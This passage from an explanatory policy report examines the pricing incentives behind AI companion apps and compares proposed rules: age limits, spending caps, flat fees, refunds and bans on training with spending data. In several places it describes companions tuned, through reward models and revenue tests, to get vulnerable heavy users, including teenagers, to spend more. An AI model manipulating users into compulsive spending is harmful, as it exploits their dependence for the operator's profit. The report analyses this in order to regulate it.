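The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker for small companies. Seewa AI had $100 a month in revenue when its founder spoke to the Bureau. A developer with that little revenue couldn't pay a large judgment and might not expect anyone to sue.

### Limits that operators set themselves

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in late 2025, after lawsuits by Garcia and others. The company charges a flat fee for its paid plan and gives much of its service away, so it earned little or nothing directly from many of the messages it gave up. It lost some advertising revenue and future subscribers but saved the cost of computing replies. An operator that sold messages to teenagers would have lost its profit margin on each message. The decision's cost to Character.AI is hard to measure because it depends on minors' share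 of use and revenue before the change, and some minors had presumably lied about their age.

Smaller apps tried to attract the users Character.AI turned away. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Noé Campo promoted Seewa AI on Discord and kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for the same purpose. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter drew its early users from Character.AI communities, though some may have arrived before the age limit.

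These apps are far smaller than Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users. OpenCharacter had 100,000 and Seewa AI had nearly 400. Some users moved to them, but these figures don't show how many teenagers did, or how many stopped using companion apps. The limit may have made things worse for those who moved, since many small apps check ages with only a tick box and some developers can read private chats. Meetali Jain, whose organization represented Garcia, called the competition for these users "a race to the bottom".

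Wrtn has chosen to limit minors' use of its Korean story app, Crack, rather than ban them. Under a plan announced in September 2026, minors will need a guardian's consent to spend more than three hours a day or more than 100,000 won (about $70) a month on Crack. Money Today reports that Wrtn intends to apply both limits from early 2027. Nearly half of Crack's users are teenagers, so an age limit like Character.AI's would cost Wrtn far more.

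Both limits are generous. Crack's users average a little over two hours a day. The three-hour daily limit allows 21 hours a week, while Korean teenagers spend about 27 hours a week on the internet in total. The payment limit is more than four times the roughly $16 a month that Sacra estimated Wrtn's story apps earned per user on average. It is also above the limits of about $28 and $56 that China set for minors' spending on games in 2019.

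The payment limit still weakens the incentive to pressure the heaviest young spenders. In the invented app, a $70 limit would stop a heavy user's bill from reaching $90, so the operator would gain $6 a month from clinging instead of $18. As with any cap, the operator would still gain from getting lighter users to spend more.

Wrtn already distinguishes adults from minors with an identity certificate issued through phone companies, which makes these limits easier to enforce than ones based on a stated age. But a guardian can remove them, and Wrtn can change its policy at any time. Wrtn announced the plan during a dispute over whether Crack should count as a game, so the limits may also be an attempt to avoid stricter rules.

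### Proposals that act on price

The Autonomy Institute, a British research organization, has called for a ban on features that make money from dependence, including paid "relationship upgrades" and scarcity tactics. In its 2025 survey, 17% of Britons aged 18 to 24 said they had felt dependent on an AI companion. The proposed ban would stop some of the most objectionable sales, but operators could still charge for ordinary messages. To change what operators earn from those messages, lawmakers would need to regulate the price itself, for adults as well as minors.

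The table shows four possible rules applied to the invented app, assuming everyone stays and sends as many messages as before, except where a cap stops the chat.

| Rule | Light user's monthly bill | Heavy user's monthly bill | Value of one more message from a heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $60 | 1.2 cents |
| $30 monthly spending cap | $2 | $30 | Nothing, once the user reaches the cap |
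| Flat fee that keeps total profit the same | $7.80 | $7.80 | −0.8 cents |
| Refund of half of heavy users' spending | $2 | $30 | 0.2 cents |
| Ban on training with spending data | $2 | $60 | 1.2 cents |

#### Spending caps for adults

A spending cap restricts only people who would otherwise spend more, so it costs light users nothing unless the operator raises prices to make up for lost income. The main objection is that some adults know what they are buying and can afford it. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study thought his companion was worth the $40 he paid. A cap would treat him the same as someone who had borrowed the money and wanted to stop.

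Caps also raise a privacy problem. To stop people from spending $30 on each of several apps, somebody would have to track their payments across all of them. That record would show who pays for AI friends and lovers, and a leak could be humiliating. A separate cap on each app would not require shared tracking but would be easier to get around.

A less restrictive rule would require every adult to choose a monthly limit before buying credits and wait a day before raising it. People could still choose to spend $200, but they couldn't raise the limit on impulse in the middle of an absorbing scene. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people offered a similar tool for social media chose to use it, which gives the rule some support. The rule would do less for people who set a high limit and regret it later.

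#### Flat fees

A law requiring flat fees would remove the reward for extra messages, but light users would pay more. In the invented app, the operator earns $780 a month from all 100 users. To earn the same from a flat fee, it would have to charge each user $7.80 a month, nearly four times what light users pay now. Heavy users would each save more than $52 a month.

Light users might not accept this. If all 90 left, each of the ten remaining users would have to pay more than $24 just to cover the cost of their own replies. An operator could prevent this by selling plans with different allowances, but it would once more profit from pushing users past the smaller allowance. It could also switch to advertising.

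#### Refunds

Refunds can apply to credits that users haven't spent or to messages they have already received. If users could always exchange unspent credits for cash, they might spend them more carefully because each credit would still be worth real money. An operator could also no longer profit from forgotten balances, though it would still earn its full margin on every message users sent. A refund in credits, like the one Wrtn gave after the Cracker Baking event, would not have these effects.

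Refunds for past messages would reduce the operator's margin on each message. If an operator expected to return a share *r* of a user's payments, one more message would earn (1 − *r*)*p* − *c*. At the invented app's prices, the operator would lose money on each extra message if it had to return more than 60% of the payment, so encouraging a user to overspend would be unprofitable.

But the operator has already paid for the computing, and some people would enjoy a month of conversation and then ask for their money back. Operators would probably raise prices to cover these claims, so light users would pay part of the cost. Limiting refunds to compulsive users would reduce abuse. But those users might have to prove their condition with medical records or private chats, and many people would rather lose $60 than let a stranger read their chats.

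#### Keeping spending data out of training

A ban on training with spending data would stop an operator from teaching its companion directly which replies lead to purchases. Adults could still buy as much as they liked, and prices for light users wouldn't have to rise. But the ban wouldn't change what the operator earns per message, and engagement data could replace much of the missing spending data, especially in an app with no free messages.

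A ban on training reward models with payment data would matter more in apps with a free allowance, where heavy users can account for nearly all the paid messages. Without that data, a reward model would learn somewhat more from light users and might be less able to identify the people most likely to pay. The ban would also have to cover live tests that compare versions by revenue, because the operator could use them to get a similar result.

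Enforcing it would require inspectors to examine training data, test results and release decisions. Operators would object that these are trade secrets, and users might not want inspectors reading their chats. SB 1119 partly addresses these concerns by letting operators impose security and confidentiality rules on auditors. Lawmakers would also need a safety exception so that operators could still use spending data to train a system to notice that someone's bill had risen from $20 to $900 and offer to stop the charges.

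The adults whom Eom and colleagues interviewed might accept rules of this kind more readily than a ban on companions. All 20 were committed users recruited through Reddit, so they don't represent users in general. They opposed both banning companions and leaving companies unregulated, and some felt stigmatized by safety features meant to protect them. A rule about what operators may train on would at least place the burden on the company without interrupting anyone's conversation.
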